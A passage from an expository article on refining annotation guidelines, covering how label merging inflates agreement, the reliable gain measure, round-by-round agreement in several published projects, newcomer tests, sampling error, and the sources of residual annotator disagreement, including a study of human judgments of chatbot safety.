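Merging two labels can never lower the percentage of items on which annotators agree, because existing matches remain and any mismatches between those two labels become matches. *Managing Uncertainty in Semantic Tagging* (Cinková, Holub and Kríž, 2012) gives an example with the verb "submit". Three annotators sorted 50 sentences into patterns such as presenting a document to an authority, giving in to a superior force, and accepting a rule without complaint. Comparing the annotators two at a time gives 150 comparisons, of which 130 matched, or 87 percent. Two merges, made without anyone rereading a sentence, raised this to 146, or 97 percent.

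Kappa is harder to raise by merging labels than percentage agreement is. Suppose two annotators sort 100 comments into "spam", "attack" and "acceptable". They agree on 40 spam comments, 20 attacks and 20 acceptable comments. On each of the other 20, one annotator chooses "attack" and the other "acceptable", and each chooses "attack" ten times. Kappa is 0.70. If the team merges "spam" and "attack" into "remove", agreement stays at 80 percent but kappa falls to 0.52. The annotators never confused spam with attacks, so the merge removed a reliable distinction without resolving any disagreements. OntoNotes used percentage agreement, which doesn't fall after a bad merge of this kind.

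A team can measure how much of an improvement came from merging by applying the merge to the previous round's labels and recalculating agreement. If agreement in the old round was 0.60 before the merge and 0.75 after it, and agreement in the new round is 0.78, then merging accounts for 0.15 of the rise. Clearer wording, practice and chance together account for the other 0.03. Duffield and colleagues don't give this breakdown for their 307 regrouped verbs, so it is unclear how many improved as "split" did and how many as "roll" did.

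### Pricing a merge

Cinková and colleagues proposed a measure called reliable gain to help teams decide whether to merge labels. It increases with the information a label carries and decreases when annotators confuse that label with another.

Let p(t) be the share of all assigned labels that are t. Then take every pair of annotators' answers that includes t at least once, and let p(u|t) be the share of those pairs in which the other answer is u. The reliable gain of t is

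RG(t) = p(t|t) · log₂[p(t|t) / p(t)] − Σ p(u|t) · log₂[p(u|t) / p(u)]

where the sum covers every label u other than t. The first term is large when annotators match on t much more often than its frequency would suggest. The second lowers the score when they mix t up with u more often than u's frequency would suggest. The average of these scores, weighted by how often annotators use each label, is the score for the whole label set. The team merges labels when doing so raises that average.

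Suppose two annotators label 200 comments as "not", "mild attack" or "severe attack". They always agree on which 140 are "not". On the 60 attacks, they choose between "mild" and "severe" by tossing coins, so they both choose "mild" 15 times, both choose "severe" 15 times and split 30 times. "Mild" then appears in 45 pairs of answers, of which a third match and two thirds don't. Each of the two attack labels makes up 15 percent of the total, so

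RG(mild) = 1/3 · log₂(0.333/0.15) − 2/3 · log₂(0.667/0.15) = 0.384 − 1.435 = −1.051

"Severe" has the same score. "Not" has a score of log₂(1/0.7), or 0.515, because the annotators never confuse it with another label. The average is 0.7 × 0.515 − 0.3 × 1.051, or about 0.05 bits per comment. If the team merges the two attack labels, the average rises to 0.88 bits.

The result depends on how often the annotators disagree about severity. The last column of the table gives mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one annotator's label reduces uncertainty about the other's.

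| Splits among 60 attacks | Reliable gain, separate labels | Reliable gain, merged | Mutual information, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.18 |

With 30 splits, merging loses no information about severity, because the coin tosses carried none. If there are no splits, merging loses 0.30 bits per comment, or one yes-or-no answer for each of the 30 percent of comments that are attacks. By reliable gain, the team should merge once annotators split on more than about one attack in eight.

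Mutual information after the merge is 0.88 in every row. Merging can never increase it, so a team that used only this measure would never have a reason to merge. Reliable gain is sometimes higher after merging, but only because its formula subtracts points for confusion. The size of that penalty is a judgment about how much harm disagreement does, and the people running a website might reasonably judge it differently.

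For "submit", the two merges raised the average from 0.62 to 1.27 bits. They also lowered the maximum the labels could convey under perfect agreement from 1.61 bits to 1.27. One merge combined giving in to a superior force with accepting a rule, two patterns that appeared in only six of the 50 sentences. Six sentences are enough to make a team doubt the distinction between two labels, but it should look at more before dropping the distinction permanently.

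The measure also has a small flaw, because a label can score higher with some disagreement than with perfect agreement, although Cinková and colleagues write that perfect agreement gives the highest gain. After merging, the most common pattern of "submit" contributes 0.425 despite four disagreements, but it would contribute only 0.412 with perfect agreement. This happens because the formula adds points when annotators confuse two labels less often than the labels' frequencies would suggest. The measure can identify labels that annotators badly confuse, but small differences in the score mean little.

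### Whether merging is real progress

A team can reach perfect agreement under any guideline by merging labels until only one remains. This is a good reason to distrust rising agreement in a project that merged labels, because the annotators may be no better at the original task than they were in the first round.

People who merge labels can reply that an unreliable distinction was already worth little. If two trained readers can't agree on which sense of "roll" applies when a baby rolls, a machine can't learn the difference from their labels, and anyone who uses those labels is relying on noise.

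Machine results seem to support this reply. Duffield and colleagues cite a system that chose the right verb sense 86.7 percent of the time with the grouped senses, and scored over 16 percent lower with the fine-grained ones. Ning and colleagues trained the same system on both sets of temporal labels, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.48 with the original labels and 0.69 with those from MATRES. However, the revised labels also made each system's test easier. A weather forecaster who only has to predict whether it will rain will be right more often than one who must also predict how much. Better evidence would come from testing the systems on a task that stayed the same, for example by checking whether a translation program made fewer mistakes after training on the merged senses.

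The reply also assumes that when annotators disagree, there is no real distinction to find. Suppose that attacks do differ in severity and that each annotator independently judges it correctly 90 percent of the time. Two annotators will then disagree on 18 percent of attacks, enough for the team to merge the labels by reliable gain. A majority vote among five such annotators would be correct about 99 percent of the time, so the team would have lost a distinction that it could have recovered by hiring three more people. A majority vote helps much less when annotators disagree because they hold different standards, since it mostly reflects whichever standard is more common.

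A team should find out why annotators disagree before it merges labels. If the disagreements are slips, it should keep the labels and add annotators or training. If they are hard cases, it can try a different criterion, as OntoNotes did with "split". Merging makes sense when new criteria have failed and nobody needs the distinction. A website that bans people for severe attacks but only warns them for mild ones needs the distinction. Merging the two labels would raise agreement, but moderators would have to judge each attack's severity without a guideline.

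## What agreement does from round to round in reported projects

Most published evidence on refinement consists of agreement figures from successive rounds. Few projects report a figure for every round, and those that do rarely run more than six rounds. Their figures still give a rough picture of how fast agreement rises and the level at which it stops rising.

### Six projects

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, searched tweets about COVID-19 and immigration for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, sorted criticisms from peer reviews into kinds of "lazy thinking", such as dismissing a result because it isn't surprising. Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal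 News Corpus*, labeled whether sentences from protest news contain both a cause and its effect. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* gives figures for six tasks from management research, including labeling the purpose of each message in customer-service chats.

In the other two projects, annotators marked passages within a document. Su, He and colleagues (2016), in *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*, marked risk factors for heart disease in Chinese hospital records. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, in *Auto-AdvER*, marked passages in car advertisements about a car's condition, its history and extras offered with the sale. Kappa doesn't suit such tasks, because nobody can count the passages that both annotators left unmarked. Both projects therefore used F1, which treats one annotator's marks as the answer key for the other's and doesn't correct for chance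 agreement.

| Project | Annotators | Items per round | What changed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor and Oostdijk | 3 | 36, then 40 new tweets each time | A breakdown of each argument, then a definition of scope | Alpha 0.02 in set 1, 0.45 in set 3, 0.31 in set 4 |
| Purkayastha and colleagues | 2 | 50 criticisms, the same 50, then 50 new ones | Extra labels and fuller descriptions, then examples | Kappa 0.31, 0.38, 0.52 |
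| *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, chat messages | 3 | 81, 101 and 100 new messages | Definitions, through discussion | Kappa 0.13, 0.53, 0.55 on the first try |
| Tan and colleagues | 5, later in two groups | Varied, with a much larger round 4 | Descriptions and examples, then nothing from round 3 | Alpha 0.30, 0.48, 0.26, 0.37, 0.49 in rounds 2 to 6 |
| Su and colleagues | 2 | Records of 15 patients | Examples and some rules | F1 0.81, 0.98, 0.96, 0.99, 0.99 |
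| Ventirozos and colleagues | Teams of 2 and 3 | Ten iterations | Labels and definitions | F1 only after the last iteration |

Agreement typically starts low, rises sharply once or twice and then improves little. On the chat messages, kappa rose by 0.40 between the first two samples and by 0.02 between the next two. Agreement on the hospital records was close to the maximum by the second round. The finished collection has about 16 marked passages per patient, or about 240 for every 15 patients, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.99 is about six passages.

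Su and colleagues attributed their low first score to annotators who didn't yet know the guideline or the software. Linguists had tested the draft on sample records until they found nothing more to change, so the first round used a text that other teams might have considered finished. The task also left little room for judgment. For example, annotators marked every blood-pressure reading under hypertension, even a normal 120/80.

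Agreement among the peer-review annotators was still rising when the project stopped revising its guidelines, and the third version brought a larger gain than the second. The Causal News Corpus fits the pattern worst, because its guideline had stopped changing by the third round, yet alpha then fell from 0.48 to 0.26 before rising to 0.49. The drop of 0.22 under an unchanged guideline is slightly larger than the whole rise in the peer-review project. When a project does revise its guideline between rounds, agreement could easily change by this much for other reasons.

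Tan and colleagues suggest that the large fourth round tired the annotators, and they trace most of the fall to one person. Leaving him out raises alpha to 0.39, which recovers about 60 percent of the drop. But leaving out whoever disagrees most will usually raise agreement, even if everyone was equally careful, so this doesn't prove he was at fault. The annotators cleared up some misunderstandings before the next round, and agreement recovered without a new rule.

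Ventirozos and colleagues ran more iterations than any other project in the table. A university team drafted the labels and guidelines, and data scientists from a car-sales website criticized them and later tried them on advertisements. The project measured agreement only at the end, so its record can't show whether the tenth iteration improved on the fifth.

### The enthymeme corpus, set by set

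Before their series began, Pastor and Oostdijk developed a first guideline from an exploratory phase in which two annotators and a referee labeled 313 tweets. Three volunteers, all master's students in linguistics, then labeled 36 more as "implicit premise", "implicit conclusion" or "none". Alpha was 0.100 for these three labels and 0.018 when the researchers merged the two kinds of implicit content, so agreement was close to chance.

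The annotators did not yet have finished guidelines. The researchers had asked them to devise their own categories of cases under each label, rank cases from easy to hard, and compare notes at a meeting. The aim was to find a few essential criteria rather than accumulate a long list of rules.

For set 2, the annotators had to write out each tweet's argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, and mark the missing part. For example, one tweet promotes a government plan for immigration. Its first premise is that stopping people smugglers is desirable, its second is that the plan will stop them, and its unstated conclusion is that people should support the plan. Annotators also had to name the pattern of argument, which here runs from a goal to a means of achieving it. If they didn't know the name, they wrote out the pattern's general form.

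This breakdown gave annotators a procedure, like the two questions Ning and colleagues used about which event could have started first, but it didn't define enthymemes any more precisely. An annotator who felt that a tweet implied something now had to write down what it left out, and the others could see whether they had found the same thing. Agreement improved in set 2.

Discussion in the meetings kept returning to which implicit claims were controversial enough to count. Some tweets made general political points only loosely connected to either topic. For set 3, the researchers defined controversial content as anything that could influence people's opinions, perceptions or behavior regarding COVID-19 or immigration. They also split both topics into subtopics and gave examples for each. Alpha then rose to 0.454. Annotators presumably now chose "none" when a tweet's unstated claim was outside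 this scope, so the definition settled such tweets by convention. Alpha for three labels also rose, to 0.412, so merging labels doesn't explain the improvement.

In set 4, alpha fell to 0.310. The researchers reviewed the annotations and blamed Annotator 1, whose work was good at times but deteriorated in streaks. For several tweets in a row, particularly toward the end of a set, this annotator's reconstructions went off topic or didn't follow the required structure. These streaks suggest tiredness, because someone who understood a rule differently would disagree wherever it applied, early or late in the set. The researchers left Annotator 1 out of the final phase.

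The agreement figures don't fit this explanation well. In set 4, Annotators 1 and 3 had a kappa of 0.746, far higher than the three-way figure. If the two merged labels were about equally common, Annotators 1 and 3 disagreed on about five of the 40 tweets, while Annotator 2 disagreed with both of them on about 16. Removing Annotator 1 would have left Annotators 2 and 3, whose kappa was at most 0.2.

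Both findings could still be correct. The researchers looked at the written reconstructions, and two people can label the same tweet "implicit" while supplying different missing premises. Annotator 1's lapses may have been real without causing much of the fall in alpha.

If the labels were equally common, the three annotators were unanimous on about 24 tweets in set 3 and 19 in set 4, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The earlier rise is harder to attribute to chance, because in set 1 they were unanimous on only nine or ten of 36 tweets, about as many as if they had tossed coins. But each change to the guideline came with another meeting and a new set of tweets, so it is unclear how much the breakdown and the definition of scope each contributed.

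Five new annotators labeled the finished collection of 1,482 tweets, with an alpha of 0.516, higher than any the researchers report for the development sets. The researchers had first tried out the guideline on new people, partly to select the best of them, so some of the improvement may come from that selection.

### Better text or more experienced annotators

Most rounds end with a meeting, which changes the annotators as well as the guideline. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) describes four senior law students who developed a codebook for classifying passages from US Supreme Court opinions and measured their reliability every week for a semester. Despite their training, they needed weeks to become consistent. If people improve that much through practice, agreement would rise for a while even if nobody changed the guideline.

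Krippendorff's solution is to test reliability on coders who have only the written instructions and don't consult each other. Four of the six projects tried something similar.

| Project | People who developed the guideline | People who had only the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Purkayastha and colleagues, final version | Kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.48 |
| *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, chat messages | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.23 |
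| Ventirozos and colleagues | F1 0.88 | F1 0.73, one newcomer compared with each developer |
| Tan and colleagues | Alpha 0.35 | Kappa 0.02 |

Purkayastha and colleagues went further than the other projects by testing every version of their guideline on newcomers. Two PhD students developed the guideline, which covers lazy thinking in peer reviews, from the existing instructions for reviewers at language-technology conferences. The second version took two labels and some fuller descriptions from an older set of instructions, and the third added a worked example for each kind of lazy thinking. A new group of PhD students with reviewing experience then labeled the same material under all three versions. Their kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.36 to 0.48, while the developers' rose from 0.31 to 0.38 to 0.52.

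The newcomers had no part in developing the guideline, so this result shows that unwritten rules the developers had agreed on cannot explain the whole rise.

This doesn't rule out an effect of practice. The same newcomers worked under all three versions, so if they took them in order, they had already labeled the first 50 criticisms twice before starting the third. The third version also added 50 new criticisms. If those were easier, agreement would have risen in both groups, and the two series would have looked just as similar. A stronger design would give each version to a separate group of newcomers and have all the groups label the same fresh criticisms. Any difference between groups would then come from the text of the guidelines or from chance, and larger groups would reduce the role of chance.

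The study of management tasks found a much larger gap. In its workflow, SILICON, three research assistants refine the definitions through rounds of discussion. Each then drafts a guideline, and they merge the drafts. The rounds therefore mostly measured agreement among people who had been talking to each other, before the final text existed. Three other research assistants who had not helped develop the guideline then received the finished version, and they agreed less than the developers on all six tasks.

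For the chat messages, the developers' kappa was 0.13 on their first attempt, when they had only preliminary definitions. Newcomers with the finished guideline reached 0.23, and the developers reached 0.61. By a rough calculation, the text accounts for about a fifth of the improvement, and practice and shared memory account for the rest. In the peer-review project, agreement rose by 0.16 among newcomers, about three quarters of the developers' rise of 0.21, although the newcomers' practice may have contributed. Both estimates compare different people, and the first also compares different messages, so they show only that the text's share can vary a great deal.

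In the other two comparisons, the newcomers also had less expertise. The extra annotator of car advertisements joined after the guideline was final and wasn't an expert on cars. Tan and colleagues gave their manual to 44 paid online workers without screening them, and the workers labeled 192 of 250 answers "causal" even though only half the sentences were. The researchers had also picked just over half of the 50 sentences because they were complex and had divided their own annotators. The kappa was 0.02, so the manual didn't work for these workers on these sentences. It may have worked better for students who had to read all of it.

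A fair version of Krippendorff's test would use newcomers with the same background as the developers. The newcomers would practice on unrelated items until they knew the software, without discussing how to interpret the rules. Any gap that remained between the groups would be good evidence that the developers follow some rules they haven't written down.

### Labeling the same items again

The SILICON figures show how much agreement could rise when the research assistants relabeled a sample they had just discussed. Each arrow in the table goes from the agreement on their first attempt at a sample to the agreement on their last.

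| Task | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Larger final sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of business proposal | 0.46 → 0.83 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Product attributes mentioned in a review | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.38 → 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Purpose of a chat message | 0.13 → 0.41 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Whether a chat breaks down | 0.21 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether a product description conveys connectedness | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
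| Kind of connectedness | 0.33, second attempt only | 0.61 → 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The research assistants sorted business proposals from online organizations, whose members vote on them, into six types, such as marketing and security. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.83 when they labeled the first sample a second time, and the team could have reported that gain if it had stopped there. On a new sample, kappa was 0.40. It rose to 0.79 when the assistants repeated that sample, then fell to 0.51 on the next one. Across new samples, kappa rose by about 0.07 from the first to the last.

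Most of what the assistants learned about business proposals seems to have applied only to the proposals they had discussed. The gain on chat messages, however, carried over to new samples. Agreement on chat breakdowns was even higher on the first attempt at the second sample than on the last attempt at the first. A team can't tell whether its gain will carry over until it labels something new.

Purkayastha and colleagues used the same 50 criticisms for the first two versions of their guidelines, so part of the rise in agreement from 0.31 to 0.38 may come from repetition. The third figure, 0.52, is from new criticisms and doesn't have this problem.

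### Chance and the decision to stop

Suppose two annotators label 40 tweets and agree on 73 percent of them, while chance agreement is 50 percent. Kappa is 0.46, and its standard error by the usual approximation is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 40) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.14

The true value could therefore lie anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.73. If nothing changed from round to round, the best and worst of four such rounds would still differ by about 0.29 on average, and three rounds would come out in rising order one time in six. Distinguishing a rise of 0.10 between two rounds from chance would require about 600 items per round, far more than any of the small pilots had.

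In these series, the smaller changes in agreement amount to only a few items. The peer-review project had many labels, so chance agreement was low, perhaps 15 percent. At that level, the developers' gain of 0.07 from the second version is about three criticisms out of 50, and the newcomers' gain of 0.04 is about two. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the swings in the Causal News Corpus, whose rounds were larger, with 311 sentences in the last one.

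Stopping once agreement reaches a threshold can make chance look like progress. Suppose a team's true kappa stays at 0.46, and the team labels 40 new items per round until its measured kappa is at least 0.6. Each round has about a 16 percent chance of reaching 0.6, so the team has about a 58 percent chance of reaching it within five rounds without improving. The last kappa it published would then be its highest.

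If teams often stopped after a round in which agreement was high by chance, agreement should fall when they label a larger sample afterward. In SILICON's final samples of 109 to 195 items, kappa fell clearly for product attributes, from 0.69 to 0.57, stayed the same for chat breakdowns, and rose for the other four tasks. Luck in the final round therefore doesn't explain much of the improvement in these tasks.

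Selective publication is harder to check. A team whose agreement rose has a reason to publish the figures from every round, as evidence that its guideline works, while a team whose agreement stayed flat may report only the last figure or none. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) is an exception. It reports only modest improvements from attempts to raise agreement on three types of legal argument, and it keeps those types in the published data anyway. It also cites earlier work showing that many studies of legal texts use a single annotator or report no agreement.

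Several of the six projects published coefficients between 0.35 and 0.6, so a minimum of 0.8 can't have been a condition for reporting them. More likely, researchers report their rounds when they think they are worth describing. Projects that revised a guideline several times without raising agreement are probably underrepresented in the published series.

### From agreement to the hard-case rate

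Agreement usually rises at first as guidelines are revised, and some of that rise remains with new items and new annotators. The rise alone doesn't show that hard cases became rarer, because annotators also disagree through careless mistakes. A team can calculate a range for the number of hard cases, but for most of these projects that range is very wide.

In set 3 of the enthymeme corpus, the three annotators split on about 16 of 40 tweets. These splits could all have been slips, with the guideline leaving nothing in doubt, or they could all have come from hard cases. Three people guessing between two labels will all match a quarter of the time, so 16 splits could come from about 22 hard cases. The share of hard cases was therefore between zero and about 55 percent. In set 4, with about 21 splits, the upper limit was about 70 percent, so the share could have fallen, stayed the same or risen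 between the two sets.

Very high agreement is more informative. In the last round of the hospital records project, the annotators differed on about three of 240 passages. If annotators guess on hard cases and differ on half of them, hard cases probably made up no more than 2 or 3 percent of passages. This assumes that the annotators agreed because of the text and not because they had discussed earlier disagreements. This project's rules also required the least judgment, so its result is weak evidence about tasks like finding personal attacks.

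A few of the projects measured annotators' doubt more directly than agreement does. Purkayastha and colleagues asked annotators how confident they were. Confidence was mostly low under the first version of the guidelines, medium under the second and higher still under the third. People who can't find a rule for an item tend to be unsure of their answer, so this is some evidence that the later versions left fewer criticisms in doubt, although practice also makes people more confident.

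Tan and colleagues report that major changes to their guideline overturned 33 earlier labels. That is under 1 percent of the 3,559 sentences in the finished corpus, but a larger share of the sentences labeled before those changes. The curator searched for affected sentences instead of relabeling a random sample, so the true number may be higher. The count measures how stable the labels were, not the hard-case rate.

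The car advertisement project comes closest to listing its hard cases. The two developers marked 586 passages with identical boundaries and gave different labels to only seven, or 1.2 percent. Six of the seven mentioned servicing or the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. For example, one developer read "Recent service" as part of the car's history and the other as its present condition. "12 months MOT" can describe a certificate the car already has or one the seller promises to supply, and it has each label six times in the finished annotations. These disagreements look more like one recurring doubt than unrelated mistakes. Ventirozos and colleagues counted them only once, after the tenth iteration, so the count can't show whether they were becoming rarer.

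## Disagreement that clearer wording does not remove

Adding a rule about servicing and MOT certificates would probably settle six of the seven passages that the car-advertisement developers labeled differently. Other disputes are harder to settle by rewriting the guideline, because some comments have two meanings and some annotators understand a rule but disagree with it.

### Four sources of disagreement

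When two annotators give the same comment different labels, one of them may have made a mistake. For example, a tired annotator might overlook the exception for readers who quote an insult, and change the label as soon as someone points out the exception.

The guideline may also have a gap. Both annotators know that "Bob_is_a_liar" is a username, but neither can find a rule about usernames.

A comment can also be read in two ways. "Nice one, Einstein" could be praise or mockery, and the rest of the thread may not show which. Annotators who agree that mockery is an attack and praise isn't may still label the comment differently.

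Annotators can disagree because their values differ. Suppose one reader posts a recipe for lamb and another replies, "You're paying people to torture animals." Two annotators might understand the reply the same way, but one considers it fair moral criticism and the other thinks it demeans the cook.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives a similar classification for judgments about what a text implies, with ten causes of disagreement under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, underspecified guidelines and annotator behavior. Tasks that call for moral judgment also need a heading for values.

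Clearer wording mainly fills gaps in the guideline. In an invented example, a website's two annotators disagree on 20 of 100 comments. The team then revises the guideline thoroughly and tests it on 100 similar comments.

| Source | Disputed before | Disputed after | What could reduce the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 6 | 6 | Training, shorter shifts, a second look |
| Gaps | 7 | 1 | More rules |
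| Two readings | 4 | 4 | More context, or a convention |
| Values | 3 | 3 | A ruling that overrides annotators' own views |
| Total | 20 | 14 | |

If both annotators use "attack" for 30 percent of comments, kappa rises from 0.52 to 0.67. Correcting the slips and closing the last gap in the guideline as well would raise kappa to 0.83 and leave seven disputes, which are the residual disagreement.

The floor in the hard-case rate would be higher than 7 percent, because two annotators will agree about half the time on a comment that divides annotators evenly. Seven disagreements per 100 comments would therefore imply about 14 hard cases.

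A tie-breaking rule would reduce the remaining disagreement. If annotators had to choose "not" whenever they couldn't tell whether a remark was sarcastic, they could agree on "Nice one, Einstein" without knowing what the commenter meant.

### Judgments that stay divided as raters are added

Some of the best evidence that clearer wording cannot remove all disagreement comes from natural language inference, a task in which people judge from one sentence whether a second is true. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and had 50 paid online workers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

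The researchers used the shape of the ratings to distinguish noise from real division. If people agree on the answer and some make mistakes, the ratings should form one hump around that answer, whereas two camps should produce two humps. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several. They then compared how well each curve predicted the ten ratings.

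The ratings for most pairs had a single peak, but about 20 percent of pairs had a substantial second one. Where the two fitted curves differed, the one with more peaks usually predicted the unseen ratings better. On one pair, raters were divided over whether swatting something is always forceful. Recruiting more raters would measure such a split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed because they lacked context. They asked for judgments about single words, then sentences, then sentences with a paragraph before them. With each addition of context, the variance of the ratings rose, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, most people thought boating might or might not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided boating ruled out picnicking.

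Longer texts are more tiring, so carelessness could explain some of this increase. But random mistakes shouldn't create separate camps, and the advantage of the curve with several humps also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. The researchers call this part of their study exploratory.

This evidence makes slips an unlikely explanation for the divided pairs. It can't separate gaps from double readings, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions short and told people to use their best judgment. A rule that swatting is always forceful would probably settle that pair. The researchers accept that a highly prescriptive approach might control such disagreements, but they wanted to know what people infer without being told what to infer. The 20 percent figure comes from short sentences that they had balanced across expected answers, so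 it isn't an estimate for ordinary text.

Discussion might resolve some disagreements. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports similar disagreement about sentences like "she started the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. It attributes the disagreement to people finding it hard to imagine a scenario other than their own, and suggests that workers who shared their scenarios would reach a consensus. They may do so on the sentences they discuss, but the consensus might not extend to new ones. The research assistants who sorted business proposals for SILICON agreed far more on proposals they had discussed than on new ones.

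In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. Such differences can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree or several answers are correct. Plank excludes errors such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all be correct.

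Plank's article is a position paper that cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 20 percent as part of its evidence, so it doesn't provide a second measurement of the floor. She also says researchers still need a theory of what separates an error from a hard case.

### Seven tasks after one revision

A better test of whether some disagreement always remains would start with a guideline that a team had already refined. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven tasks, with guidelines adapted from commercial projects. Ten professional annotators first labeled about 50 items per task and raised questions. The researchers answered them, revised each guideline once, and collected five independent labels for each of 1,500 items per task.

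| Task | Labels | Kappa | Four or five agree | Two or three agree | No leading label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a bill | 31 | 0.84 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Image classification | 24 | 0.81 | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| How identifiable an image is | 3 | 0.59 | 62.3% | 36.6% | 1.1% |
| Whether an image matches a text | 3 | 0.56 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Type of social media text | 15 | 0.45 | 44.8% | 53.3% | 1.9% |
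| Disease privacy | 2 | 0.39 | 80.1% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Medical terms in a text | 22 | F1 0.82 | 61.1% | 33.9% | 5.0% |

Careless mistakes alone are unlikely to explain these figures. The disease privacy task has two labels, and annotators split three to two on about 20 percent of items. If every item had a clear answer and each annotator independently got 5 percent wrong, they would split that way on only about 2 percent of items. The rate would reach 20 percent only if each annotator were wrong about one time in six.

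Ke and colleagues argue that gaps in the guidelines don't explain the disagreement either. They would expect annotators to scatter across many labels if unclear guidelines were the main cause, but on average only about 1 percent of items had no leading label.

This argument is weak because five annotators choosing between two labels will always produce a majority, however bad the guideline. Even with many labels, a gap in the guideline usually leaves annotators hesitating between two neighboring labels.

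Ke and colleagues' own example of a boundary case looks like a gap in the guideline. Three annotators categorized a bill from the "Leisure Tea House" as "Food & Dining", and two chose "Culture & Leisure". The first category covered beverages, and the second leisure venues such as bars and card rooms. Everyone knew what a tea house was, but the guideline put it in both categories. A sentence assigning tea houses to one of them would settle this bill and others like it. They write that categories may overlap and that guidelines can hardly cover every case.

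The pilot was also too small to find most such overlaps, since 50 bills spread over 31 categories is fewer than two per category. The figures therefore show how much disagreement remained after one revision. If further revisions did not increase disagreement, the amount that clearer wording cannot remove would be at or below that level. The researchers could find out how far below by writing rules for the most common disagreements and collecting labels for new items.

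### Sorting disagreements about safety

Measuring how often people disagree doesn't show why they do, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should study both. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the reasons behind judgments of chatbot safety. They distinguish between operational failure (annotators misunderstand or misapply the task), policy ambiguity (the wording leaves room for interpretation) and value pluralism (people hold different views about harm). These correspond roughly to slips, gaps and values, although someone who misunderstands a task can make the same mistake every time.

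The researchers used an existing dataset of 350 conversations between users and chatbots. For each conversation, 123 annotators had judged whether the chatbot's response was safe, for a total of 43,050 ratings, and safety experts had supplied a reference answer.

The researchers had a language model list what each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. An algorithm used these features to build a short set of rules for each annotator that approximated their labels. One rule might be that a response is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. The researchers built a similar set from the experts' answers and looked for rules that only the annotator's set contained. They didn't ask annotators for their reasons because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

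They found three patterns:

- Some annotators marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. The researchers called this operational failure, because the task was to judge only the response.
- Others objected when a chatbot changed the subject and didn't refuse or correct the user. The researchers called this policy ambiguity, because the policy didn't specify whether deflection was good enough.
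- A third group objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the researchers also put down to ambiguity.

To look for value pluralism, Oesterling and colleagues compared rules built from the majority labels of different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

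The first category is the best supported, because the instructions stated what annotators had to judge. The other two are hard to tell apart. In the flat-Earth conversation, the chatbot changed the subject after a false claim, much like the deflection the researchers had classified as ambiguity. They called disagreement ambiguity when individuals differed from the experts and pluralism when age groups differed from each other. The classification therefore depended on which people they compared, and the comparison doesn't show why anyone objected.

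Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what annotators disagree about but not why, and that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry. They also don't estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each. They tested the method mainly on labels from five language models, and the rule sets reproduced 71 to 83 percent of those labels.

A project could separate the sources of disagreement more directly by asking annotators what each disputed comment means, which label the guideline requires and which label they would choose themselves. Different answers about the meaning suggest that the comment has two readings. If annotators agree on the meaning but not on what the guideline requires, the guideline probably has a gap. If they agree on both and differ only in their own preferences, the dispute is about values and the guideline has already settled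 the label. The method is imperfect because some people will let their values influence how they read the guideline. It also won't catch criteria drift, where one person's standard changes between batches, unless annotators answer the same questions again later.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

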